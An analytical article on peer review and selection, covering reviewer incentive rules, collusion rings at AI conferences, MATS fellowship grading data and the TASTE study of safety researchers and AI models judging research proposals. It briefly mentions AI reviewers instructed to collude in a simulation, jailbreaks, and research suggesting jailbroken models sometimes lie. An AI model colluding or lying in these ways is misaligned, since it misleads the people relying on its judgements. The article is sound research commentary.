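2 × (24 − Q)/24 positions

where Q adds up how many places each of the seven proposals stands from its place in the merged ranking, and 24 is the largest possible total. In NSF's own example, a reviewer whose ranking has a Q of 18 moves up half a position. Someone who ranked at random would average a Q of 16 and move up two thirds of a position.

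As in the telescope scheme, applicants had to predict the group's ranking instead of giving their own. Suppose a reviewer finds a fatal flaw in the most polished of the seven proposals and expects everyone else to miss it and rank the proposal first. If the reviewer puts it last and otherwise agrees with the group, Q is 12 and the bonus is one position. If the reviewer ranks it first too, the bonus is two. The scheme therefore rewards reviewers for predicting the majority's opinion, including its mistakes. Applicants who expect their colleagues to favour famous laboratories do best by favouring them too.

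The bonus is also a weak deterrent to sabotage. Moving a rival from third to last raises Q by 8, which loses the reviewer two thirds of a position, but overtaking that rival gains the reviewer a full position. A reviewer who is confident of overtaking the rival therefore still benefits from the sabotage.

### Rules that remove the incentive

Economists call a selection rule *impartial* if nobody's reviews can affect their own chance of winning. A simple way to achieve this is a *partition rule*, which divides the authors into groups and lets them judge only people in other groups. Suppose ten authors compete for four places:

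1. The organisers split them at random into two groups of five.
2. Each group ranks the members of the other.
3. The top two in each group win places.

Authors now gain nothing by marking down someone in the other group, because that person isn't competing for the same two places. But one group may be stronger than the other. If the authors are ranked from 1 (best) to 10 and one group contains authors 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, even reviewers who judge perfectly would pick authors 1 and 2 from that group and 3 and 5 from the other. Author 4 would lose out to author 5, who is worse.

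| How the four best authors are split | Probability | Deserving authors who miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Two in each group | 47.6% | 0 |
| Three in one group, one in the other | 47.6% | 1 |
| All four in one group | 4.8% | 2 |

The two best authors always win places, but the third-best misses out 17% of the time and the fourth-best 40% of the time. On average, 14% of the deserving authors lose their places. With 100 authors and 40 places, only about 5% do, because large groups are more evenly matched.

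Organisers can reduce the loss by using more than two groups and letting the reviews from outside each group determine how many places it gets. This is safe if every reviewer has the same number of points to share among the other groups, since any points withheld from one go to another and never to the reviewer's own. If peers are only choosing work for experts to read, passing three projects from each group instead of two is simpler, and all four of the best would then get through 95% of the time.

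*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proves that no fixed rule, however clever, can adequately replace random groups in a basic case, where people vote for as many of their peers as they like and the organisers must choose a set number of winners. If nobody's own votes can affect whether they win, any rule that doesn't use chance will sometimes choose only people who received no votes, even though someone else received some. This is true even if everyone but one person wins.

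The proof is short. Suppose two of Ana, Ben and Cara must win. If nobody votes, the rule has to leave someone out, say Cara. Consider the four cases in which Ana and Ben each either vote for Cara or don't, and nobody else receives a vote. Cara must win in the three cases where she receives a vote. Ana's own vote can't affect whether she wins, so the cases in which she wins come in pairs. The same goes for Ben. The total number of wins is therefore odd. But four cases with two winners each make eight wins, so no such rule exists.

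Randomized rules avoid the problem. Alon and colleagues showed that splitting people into two random groups gives the winners, on average, at least a quarter of the votes that the most popular possible set would have. Half the votes are lost on average because a vote counts only if the voter and the candidate are in different groups, and in the worst case the limit on places per group halves the total again. With more places and more groups, the guaranteed share approaches 100%. For a single winner, Olckers and Walsh describe a later rule by Fischer and Klimm that guarantees, on average, half as many votes as the most popular candidate has, which is the best possible guarantee. All these guarantees are for the worst case, and they concern popularity rather than quality.

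Impartial rules stop reviewers' reports from affecting their own results. This removes the reason to lie but doesn't give reviewers a reason to read carefully. They may make less effort, and Stelmakh and colleagues cite evidence that they do. Organisers would still need the spot checks or planted flaws that help with peer prediction.

### Pacts and rings

Reviewers can also agree to help each other. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, described how this works at large conferences in a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM. Conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. Members of a *collusion ring* tell each other the titles of their anonymous papers, hide their connections, bid for each other's work, and write glowing reviews. Some lobby the senior reviewers, and a few have sent threatening emails to honest reviewers. Littman wrote the article after three conferences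 held in 2019 found evidence of these practices, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’*.

In August, AAAI (2026), which runs a large AI conference, told its members that it had evidence of people arranging to review each other's papers. It banned pairs of authors from reviewing each other if both had bid to do so. It also promised to audit the remaining pairs and warned that offenders could face multi-year bans.

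A large conference can prevent such pairs with little loss in match quality. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, matched 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers. The previous year's method would have created 950 such pairs, while theirs created none and kept 97.2% of the match quality. Most of the 950 may have been innocent, since people in a small field want to read each other's work.

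Innocent pairs of reviewers who bid on each other's papers also make collusion rings hard to detect. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) planted simulated rings in two realistic sets of conference bids. Even when ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the planted ring by only 31%. Rings that avoided detection could get their members assigned to as many as 30% of each other's papers. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a whole conference with AI reviewers. Collusive bidding more than doubled colluders' access to their partners' papers, and colluders scored those papers about two points out of ten higher than honest reviewers did. The AI colluders had been told to favour their partners, so the size of that gap is weak evidence of how people would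 score.

Banning pairs from reviewing each other doesn't stop a ring of three, in which Ana reviews Ben, Ben reviews Cara and Cara reviews Ana. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies how to assign reviewers without creating these loops. Even then, reviewers can trade favours, for example by giving a friend's paper a good review this year in return for one next year.

No selection rule based on peers' votes resists collusion well. Alon and colleagues proved that even a rule that only has to stop pairs of people from both gaining by lying together is barely better than choosing at random. When four of ten people are selected, random choice gives the winners on average 40% of the votes for the four most popular people, and no rule that resists pairs can guarantee more than 44%. Partition rules stop people in the same group from helping each other, but members of different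 groups can still trade favours.

### Cohorts of friends and rivals

A fellowship cohort is about the worst case for these problems. Fellows who have worked alongside each other for months will recognise each other's projects without names, and they can easily arrange a pact. Each reviewer also has more influence in a small cohort. Someone who marks down three rivals can climb at most three ranks. That rarely matters among 500 applicants, but it could lift the seventh-best of ten into the last of four available places.

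The usual defences also conflict with each other. Ten fellows can each review three others without any two reviewing each other. But if a partition rule splits them into two groups of five that judge each other, there are only 25 possible pairs for 30 reviews, so at least five pairs must review each other. Three groups could avoid this by reviewing in a circle, each judging the next. However, if four places were divided among groups of four, three and three, the best four authors would match that division only 26% of the time, compared with 48% for two groups. Longer loops are unavoidable in any cohort that supplies at least one reviewer for every project, because a chain from any fellow to their reviewer, then to that reviewer's own reviewer, must eventually return to someone already in it.

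Organisers can put fellows they know to be close friends in the same group, so that they can't review each other. Bringing in reviewers who aren't competing is more effective. Two programmes with separate places could swap projects, which would remove the motive for sabotage without the drawback of an uneven split, provided that their fellows aren't also applying to the same funders. Recent graduates aren't competing for places either, though they may still favour friends or their old mentor's fellows. Fellows can still review each other's drafts for feedback, because a harsh review there doesn't benefit the reviewer.

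## Research plans at the MATS fellowship, graded by alumni

In the winter of 2023–24, the alignment fellowship MATS contracted ten of its recent alumni to grade that season's research plans, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The programme had accepted 15% of its 429 applicants. Fellows work full-time with a mentor for 10 to 12 weeks, and about three quarters now stay for an extension of 6 to 12 months.

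### What fellows write and who grades it

Halfway through the main programme, each fellow or team submits a plan of a few pages. The plan has three parts, which the alumni graded separately:

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Points | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | How AI could cause harm, and why this danger deserves attention | 20 | 15 |
| Theory of change | How the project would reduce the danger, and what could go wrong | 40 | 32 |
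| Planned activities | Experiments, outputs and timetable | 40 | 32 |
| Whole plan | | 100 | 76 |

In a fellow's plan to build a lie detector for language models, the threat model might be that a future system could hide its aims from its developers. The theory of change would be that developers could run the detector before releasing a system. The activities might be to train the detector on three models by March and test it on a fourth.

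Rocket and colleagues take the median score of 76 as a sign that most fellows can plan research well, but it also depends on how generous the graders were, and the rubric made it easy to give high marks. Most of the questions in *Research Plan* (2024), the version MATS published for the next cohort, are about whether the plan explains something, such as how feasible or neglected the work is. Only a few require graders to judge whether the explanation is right. A fluent plan that addresses every heading could therefore score well even if the idea is poor.

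MATS used the grades to give fellows feedback, to monitor its own performance and, occasionally, to help decide who got an extension. Extension decisions also depended on mentors' endorsements and outside funding, and MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. The research plan is designed to resemble an application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work. That season 42 fellows applied to the fund and 30 received money, so comparing its decisions with the alumni's grades would have been a good test of the graders.

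At the end of the programme, the audience graded each fellow's ten-minute talk. The graders included other fellows, alumni, staff and local researchers. Each talk had at least four graders and 15 on average. The typical score was 86 out of 100, which Rocket and colleagues call the median in one place and the average in another. Style accounted for 20 of the 100 points. The rubrics were different, so the gap between the alumni's 76 and the audiences' 86 isn't evidence that audiences were more lenient.

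### Plan grades against mentors' scores

MATS (2026) later analysed its records from several cohorts in 31 short reports, whose titles begin with a code. *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared plan grades with mentors' scores for the same fellows and with whether the fellows later published. SRP and FRP are successive names for the research plan. Cohort 5.0 is the winter 2023–24 cohort, and 10.0 is the summer 2026 cohort. The correlations are rank correlations, which the arcsine formula converts to approximate pairwise agreement.

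| Cohort | Fellows with both scores | Plan grade and mentor's score | Pairs in the same order | Plan grade and having published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 72 | +0.23 | 57% | +0.08 |
| 8.0 | 98 | +0.11 | 54% | −0.03 |
| 9.0 | 86 | +0.06 | 52% | +0.04 |

MATS identifies the graders of these plans only as "reviewers". The announcement *Applying to MATS* (2026) describes the process as double-blind, meaning graders and fellows don't know each other's names. Even in winter 2023–24, some graders may not have been alumni, since *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* also mentions "other contractors". The table is therefore evidence about near-peers only if MATS kept hiring mostly alumni as graders.

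The analysis is dated 10 May 2026 and names no author. Its technical notes refer to "project memory" and to a file called CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's AI coding agent reads for instructions, so someone at MATS probably had Claude do much of the work. The commentary doesn't always match the tables, which are the safer guide. For example, it calls the correlations with publication "generally positive", although they are close to zero and two of the six are negative. In *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, it describes the applicants whom mentors chose as doing "visibly" better on a policy writing test than the others, but both groups averaged 3.2.

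### Why the grades and the mentors disagree

The fall in correlation from 0.23 to 0.06 could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the 7.0 cohort runs from about 0 to 0.44. Pooling all three cohorts gives a correlation of about 0.13, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.25. Even that interval is too narrow, because teammates share one plan and one grade.

Noisy grading could also hide a real relationship. Suppose two people graded each plan and agreed about as much as ALMA's astronomers, whose rankings correlate at about 0.2. Their average grade would have a reliability of 0.33. If mentors' scores have a reliability of 0.3, the two sets of scores could correlate at no more than √(0.33 × 0.3), or 0.32, even if graders and mentors were looking for exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.13 would then correspond to an underlying correlation of about 0.4. Mentors'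 scores may well be that noisy. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, so many mentors score only one or two people, and it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects a strong fellow or a generous mentor.

MATS changed the rubric between cohorts, which makes the decline in correlation harder to interpret. But it compared ranks only within each cohort, so no single correlation mixes grades from different rubrics. The 9.0 rubric was the most ambitious, and its grades agreed least with the mentors' grades. MATS thinks this may be because the rubric measured something else, such as how far the project would reduce AI risk.

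The two scores measure different things, because graders judge a plan for a project that has barely started, while mentors judge a fellow's domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A fellow whose mentor supplied the idea could submit an excellent plan and then struggle to run the experiments. But fellows write the plan in consultation with their mentor, and MATS told them in 2024 to assume that the mentor would take it into account when evaluating them. That should have raised the correlation, so fully independent judgements might agree even less.

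Mentors' four scores also mostly measure one thing. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall factor explains between 60% and 69% of the variance in them, which means that any two of the scores correlate at roughly 0.5 to 0.6. MATS calls this a *halo effect*, in which one general impression influences every score. The scores may also correlate because good researchers are good at several things. But if the scores partly reflect how much mentors enjoyed working with someone, graders who read an anonymous plan have no way to reproduce that part of the scores and no reason to try.

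Selection probably doesn't narrow the range of ability among fellows enough to explain the low correlation MATS observed. MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants in 2026, but the fellows would be about equally able only if selection were very accurate. In *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS found that information from applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' scores in the three cohorts. If selection correlates with ability at 0.5, the chosen 5.7% still have almost 80% of the original variance in ability. A plan grade that correlated with ability at 0.50 among all applicants would then correlate at about 0.46 among fellows. Even if selection correlated with ability at 0.8, the correlation among fellows would be 0.36, well above what MATS observed.

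Timing partly explains why grades were unrelated to publications, but only for the latest cohort, 9.0, in which just 12 of 87 fellows had published anything, according to MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*. In the records for 7.0 and its extension, 56 of 73 had published, and the correlation was still only 0.08. If good grades helped fellows win extensions, those fellows also had more time to finish a paper, which should have raised the correlation. But a publication count is a crude measure that treats a minor workshop paper and an important result alike, and it depends heavily on the mentor's field.

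MATS concluded that it should keep the plans as a useful exercise for fellows but rely on mentors to judge how well fellows did. Alumni and mentors disagreed, but that doesn't establish that mentors are the better judges. To test this, MATS could hide the names on 20 plans and have three alumni and three mentors from other parts of the programme each grade all of them. At half an hour a plan, this would take the mentors 30 hours in total. MATS would learn how often alumni agree with each other, how often mentors do, and whether alumni agree with mentors less often than mentors agree with each other.

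### AI-graded selection in 2026

MATS has better data on how well it can sort a large batch of people, because in 2026 it reviewed all applications centrally for the first time and used AI to grade them. It worked like this:

1. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed.
2. A language model graded the rest against rubrics. In the track for experimental research, which attracted three quarters of applicants, research skills counted for 50% of the total, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. The model marked down research experience that was less relevant to the mentors' work.
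3. The 804 who got through applied to particular *streams*, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors interviewed or tested some of them and ranked 189.
4. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* tests how well the AI's total score predicted which applicants the mentors would rank. The AUC was 0.82 over all 1,683 applicants for experimental research and 0.68 among the 791 who reached the mentors.

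The higher figure is partly circular, because mentors could only rank applicants they saw, and which applicants they saw depended largely on the score. The table below uses MATS's counts and divides applicants into fifths by score.

| AI score | Share who reached mentors | Share whom mentors ranked | Share ranked, of those who reached mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 1% | 5% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 3% | 9% |
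| Middle fifth | 31% | 3% | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Top fifth | 100% | 29% | 29% |

Among the finalists, MATS found that the score had an AUC of 0.68. Random choices by the mentors would have given 0.5, so this is evidence that they preferred people with high scores. The 0.68 probably understates how well the score would work on an unsorted pool, since many of the weakest applicants had already been eliminated. Over the whole pool, the score would have had an AUC of about 0.68 even if mentors had chosen among the finalists at random, purely because of who reached them, but the match between the two figures is a coincidence.

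Both figures concern whom mentors wanted, and nobody yet knows who will do good research. The AI score did badly on the only independent test, a five-hour engineering exercise for a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. They designed the exercise without reference to MATS's rubrics. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the AI score and the exercise result among the 87 people who completed it. The confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.26, and everyone in the sample had already passed several rounds of selection, so a modest relationship remains possible.

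### Why rejecting weak applicants is easier than ordering strong ones

Most applicants are far below the cut-off, so a judge can make a large error about them without changing the decision. The best applicants are close together, so small errors change their order. Suppose a programme wants the best 6% of its applicants and has a score that correlates with true ability at 0.6, which is optimistic for this kind of work. Using the score to reject the bottom half would lose only about 7% or 8% of the people it wants, but if it admitted the 6% with the highest scores, about two thirds of them would not be among the best 6%.

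When good applicants are rare, rejection also looks more accurate than it is. In 2026 a language model recommended for or against each applicant for each stream. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model had recommended 251 of the 257 applicants (98%) whom streams then ranked. But it recommended 91% of all pairings of applicant and stream, so random recommendations at that rate would have caught about 91% of the ranked applicants. Only 3% of its recommendations led to a ranking. Its rejections were more informative, since mentors ranked under 1% of the applicants it rejected. However, mentors saw the recommendations and may have followed some of them.

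There may also be no single correct ranking of strong applicants. Mentors in interpretability, which studies the inner workings of AI models, favoured mathematics and research skills, while those working on controlling and overseeing AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills, according to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*. MATS compared the AI's ranking with each stream's in *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, and the correlations ranged from below zero to 0.88, although many streams had ranked fewer than ten people. A panel that grades a mixed batch of research projects would face the same problem, because its one ranking would have to serve readers who want different things.

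Selection criteria may also fail to predict how well people do once they are in the programme. In three cohorts, scores on a CodeSignal coding test predicted who got in, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78, but barely correlated with mentors' later evaluations. One possible reason is that anyone admitted despite a poor coding score must have impressed the mentors in some other way, which would hide the value of coding skill among those admitted. Similarly, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that no measure from students' applications to combined MD-PhD programmes predicted how they performed, even between the top and bottom fifths. MATS concluded that application scores could at best identify people unlikely to succeed, and that ranking within the top fifth was "largely guesswork".

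### Testing people on research itself

Some streams in 2026 tested applicants on *research taste*, the ability to tell which research directions are worth pursuing. Applicants assessed an imaginary research direction in a scenario about nanobots. Peer reviewers of proposals do something similar, so a good test could help a fellowship choose its reviewers.

In MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the test predicted mentors' choices among 393 people with an AUC of 0.63, about the same as the AI's score for the same people (0.62). The test results and AI scores were almost unrelated, so using both raised the AUC to about 0.67. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the test's top grade, 28% and 21% of those in the middle grades, and 12% of those in the lowest. The mentors seem to have seen the test results, so the test may have influenced the choices it predicted.

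MATS flagged another 24 people for cheating with AI. They averaged 64.2, nearly the same as the top grade's 64.4, so the score alone couldn't distinguish them from the best applicants. Mentors ranked only three of them. Anyone who cheated without being noticed is presumably in the top grade. Using an AI model to write reviews of research proposals is at least as easy.

The closest thing to a hackathon in MATS's records is the selection process of Neel Nanda, an interpretability mentor. In winter 2023–24, Nanda took 30 trainees through a remote course that ended with a two-week project in pairs, then admitted ten of them, mainly based on the project. In 2026, 14 trainees from Nanda's programme had failed the AI-graded stage, but mentors still ranked 57% of them, mostly through Nanda's separate process. This shows that an expert who has seen people's work may want applicants whom a rubric rejects,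 but not that the expert was right, since the same person trained and chose them.

Other second looks also found applicants whom the AI had scored too low. MATS advanced 14 applicants because they had done well on the coding test, and mentors ranked five of them, compared with none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. Mentors ranked 11% of the 118 further applicants whom MATS added to fill out the streams' lists.

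For the January 2027 MATS cohort, applicants for experimental research take standard tests of research taste and technical skill before they choose streams. If more people take the taste test, including weaker applicants, its AUC may rise without the test getting better at ranking strong applicants.

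## The TASTE study: safety researchers comparing safety proposals

The graders and mentors at MATS scored different things, so their disagreement can't establish how well either group judges proposals. A cleaner test has several researchers score the same proposals separately. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this with ten AI safety researchers. Its main purpose was to build a test for AI models, using people's preferences as the answer key, but that required first finding out how often the people agreed.

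The ten researchers came from MATS and Constellation, an independent AI safety research centre, and had six months to four years of experience. Most fellowships would consider many of them near-peers.

### How the researchers judged the proposals

To produce the proposals, Baig and colleagues started from 93 project ideas that professional researchers had pitched to fellows at Anthropic, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. They settled on 45 questions, including how to anticipate attacks by an AI system that targets the weak points in the safeguards around it. Claude wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection, mostly by AI, cut these to three. Claude then rewrote each remaining proposal in the same format, in 200 to 250 words.

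Four researchers judged the three proposals for each question:

1. Working alone, each researcher scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence in their judgement of that question. They had about six minutes per proposal.
2. The four researchers formed two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for about four minutes per proposal.
3. Each researcher revised their scores and confidence.

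A score of 1 meant a typical AI-generated idea, 3 meant an idea worthy of a research fellow, and 5 meant one worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. About half of all scores were 1 or 2, and only 2% were 5.

Baig and colleagues then took each researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question and checked whether the members of the other pair, who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher, shared it. The numbers in brackets give the number of comparisons, excluding ties.

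| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 by the arcsine formula. With 328 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 59%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. ALMA's astronomers agreed slightly more often, 56% to 57% of the time. Agreement before discussion was similar when the researchers compared proposals for different questions, which might be expected to differ more in quality, ranging from 49% to 54% depending on confidence.

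Agreement was low partly because the selection rounds had already removed the worst proposals. If a hackathon's projects had twice the standard deviation in quality, the same judges would agree about 60% of the time, which is still a weak signal.

### What discussion changed

Baig and colleagues report that discussion, combined with keeping only strongly confident judgements, raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Keeping only those judgements raised agreement to 59% without any discussion, so discussion could account for at most the remaining nine points. With only 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after, the standard error of this nine-point difference is about eight points, so chance could easily have produced it.

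The true uncertainty is larger, because the comparisons share proposals and researchers. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons and agreed with the others in 62% of them, compared with 59% across all of that researcher's judgements before discussion. Another researcher agreed with the other pair in all seven of their comparisons, and without that researcher the 68% would be 64%. Baig and colleagues point out that agreement rose for all seven researchers who had strongly confident judgements after discussion, but four of the seven had only two to four comparisons each, and the rise again mixes the effects of discussion and confidence.

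Across all judgements, agreement fell from 53% before discussion to 49% after, which is also within the range of chance. ALMA's records couldn't show whether separate panels would agree more after meeting. TASTE allows a small version of that comparison, and separate pairs agreed no more often after talking.

Discussion may still have helped people learn which of their opinions to trust. Someone who realises they misread a proposal, or who can't defend their view, may report less confidence. The strongly confident group would then contain better judgements and the other groups worse ones. This fits the table, in which agreement rose for strong confidence and fell for the rest. But after discussion, only a fifth of the comparisons involved strong confidence. Agreement on the other four fifths was 44%, so a programme that relied on them would do no better than a lottery.

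Baig and colleagues also tested whether averaging scores would work as well as discussing them. They averaged each strongly confident researcher's pre-discussion score with their partner's and found 57% agreement with the other pair. They conclude that discussion adds something that averaging doesn't. They may be right, but the 57% comes from only 44 comparisons, so it isn't clearly different from 68% either.

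### From 53% to 77%

A test for AI models needs pairs of proposals with a clear winner, so Baig and colleagues kept only those that passed three filters:

1. After discussion, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.
2. The same researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points.
3. No proposal appeared in more than ten pairs.

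The second filter made a large difference:

| Strongly confident judgements after discussion | Proposals for the same question | Proposals for different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at least one point apart | 68% | 64% |
| Scores at least two points apart | 83% | 79% |

The first two filters left 166 pairs of proposals, and the cap reduced these to 92, drawn from 50 proposals. The researchers in the other discussion pair agreed with the chosen answers 77% of the time.

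Most of the 92 pairs combined proposals from two different questions, and often neither researcher in the other pair had scored both proposals. For these, Baig and colleagues compared one outside researcher's score for each proposal, even if the two scores came from different people. This probably understates agreement a little, because some people score more generously than others. Agreement was 83% when they used only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but they note that this covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

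The 77% figure covers pairs that someone found easy to compare. A two-point gap was about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between two proposals' scores. If two judges' scores correlate at 0.4, they would order 63% of all pairs the same way, but about 75% of pairs where one of them sees a gap that large, with no improvement in either's judgment. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 8,500 post-discussion comparisons between proposals for different questions met both the confidence and the score conditions, and a fellowship sorting a batch of projects would have to judge the rest too.

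Even for easy pairs, the 77% agreement is uncertain. If the pairs dropped under the cap had been chosen at random, agreement could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%. Four proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs, and without them agreement is about 70%. Baig and colleagues also used the same judgements to justify the filters and to measure how well they worked, so agreement would probably be somewhat lower on new judgements that passed the same filters.

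Three of the ten researchers gave 79 of the 92 answers, and four gave none. Filtering by confidence therefore increases the influence of people who readily call themselves confident, whether or not they judge better. If a programme let confident reviewers decide, fellows would soon learn to report strong confidence.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, summarise 129 disagreements. The model also devised a list of causes and assigned each disagreement to one of them, so the percentages are approximate.

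| Main cause of the disagreement | Share | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading or discussion |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search or discussion |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A question to the author |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
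| They had different expectations about what would work | 23% | Experimental results |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | A decision about priorities |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

Training, discussion or better instructions could in principle resolve the disagreements from the top four causes, which make up 37% of the total. Researchers disagreed in 47% of comparisons before discussion, so resolving 37% of those disagreements would have raised the agreement rate from 53% to about 70%. The rate didn't rise, so either four minutes of discussion per proposal was too little or people who corrected their mistakes found other things to disagree about.

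Another 44% of the disagreements came from differing expectations and priorities, which conversation can clarify but not settle. For example, two researchers understood each other but kept their different rankings of proposals about *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. One preferred a project to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. The other thought that project merely restated the question, and preferred a different proposal because of research suggesting that jailbroken models sometimes lie.

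Expectations mostly concerned whether a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Training novices could make their expectations more similar, but those expectations might all be wrong. Baig and colleagues suggest assigning researchers to proposals in their own narrower area of expertise, which should at least make their expectations better informed. Organisers could also treat disagreement over expectations as useful information, because a small pilot experiment is more valuable when informed people predict different results.

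Organisers could set the priorities themselves, for example by telling reviewers to count importance twice as much as tractability. Reviewers would then agree more often, but only because the organisers had made that part of the decision for them.

### How AI models did on the same pairs

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. Each model was given the researchers' rubric and predicted which proposal a researcher had scored higher. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least accurate, at 41%. The average was 52%.

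If 19 models had guessed at random on every pair, the best would on average have scored about 60% and the worst about 40%, almost exactly the observed range. Other evidence suggests that Fable 5 had some skill. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it was 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On pairs whose proposals answered the same question, its accuracy was only 31%, though there were only 18 such pairs.

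The models seem to have done badly on those 18 because they favoured whichever proposal answered the question best, against the rubric's instructions. By Fable 5's classification of the models' written explanations, how well a proposal answered the question drove 42% of the choices between proposals for the same question, compared with 5% for different questions. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the same-question pairs. A fellowship that uses AI to compare responses to one call for proposals would face this problem.

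Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by 4 to 25 points on average, depending on the model. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, since the probabilities also shifted when a model judged the same pair twice in the same order. Models that were more sensitive to order were generally less accurate, even though Baig and colleagues averaged the results of both orders.

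Small changes in the instructions could also affect scores more than the choice of model. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when it had to predict a researcher's preference but 62% when it gave its own. Adding examples of earlier judgements raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. With examples, models often relied on crude rules, such as favouring techniques that a particular researcher seemed to like.

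Baig and colleagues then had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' own choices correlated strongly with their importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83). The researchers' choices correlated only weakly with those ratings (0.07 to 0.23), but more closely with the models' novelty ratings (0.36 to 0.51). So the models' novelty ratings captured something the researchers valued, but had almost no weight in the models' own choices. This may be poor judgement by the models. It may also reflect a scale on which 1 means a typical AI idea, since that encourages researchers to reward unusual proposals.

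Readers have objected that the study compared models with people unfairly, because the researchers could talk to a partner and revise their answers and the models couldn't. People also agreed well above chance only when they were strongly confident after discussion, so the 77% figure applies to those selected judgements, not to a researcher working alone. Other readers thought neither side had enough time or information, since the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and the models couldn't search the web. With more time, the researchers might have caught some misreadings and found earlier work they didn't know about.

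The scores also apply only to models released by July 2026 and to preferences that nobody can check. Newer models can beat people when the results are measurable. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the best human experts at designing experiments.

### How far the results apply to novices' proposals

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues secretly entered two AI-written proposals, chosen from 40, in the first selection round for Anthropic's fellowship projects. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Two proposals are too few to show how AI and human work compare, but reviewers evidently couldn't rely on style to tell them apart.

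The uniform format matters more. Every proposal in TASTE had the same structure and roughly the same length, so researchers couldn't choose between them on presentation. Novices' write-ups vary in polish, so their reviewers may agree more often than TASTE's researchers did without judging any better. But novices' work also includes some obviously poor projects, which reviewers should be able to identify, so higher agreement could also reflect sound judgment.

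The published figures may somewhat overstate how much researchers agree. Baig and colleagues also collected judgements on 24 other questions, using a slightly different method and only four of the researchers, but left them out because agreement was much lower. They took the low agreement as a sign of poor data, but it could equally mean that researchers often disagree this much.

The main limitation is that nobody carried out the projects, so the correct answer for each pair is one researcher's preference, which outsiders shared 77% of the time. If safety researchers currently underrate a whole line of work, the people who supplied and checked the answers would probably make the same mistake. A model or novice that correctly favored that work would then be marked wrong.

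### Judging arguments instead of proposals

Researchers agree much more when they judge a single argument. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected texts that defend positions on subjects including AI safety, ethics and decision theory, and rated 951 objections to them. They reason that people who can't agree whether a theory is true can often agree whether a particular objection damages it. The raters scored each objection from 0 to 1 on criteria including how central its target is to the position, how far it refutes that target and how much of it is true, and they also gave an overall score.

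One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objector replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored this objection 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another objector says the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The same raters scored this objection 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first objection 0.9.

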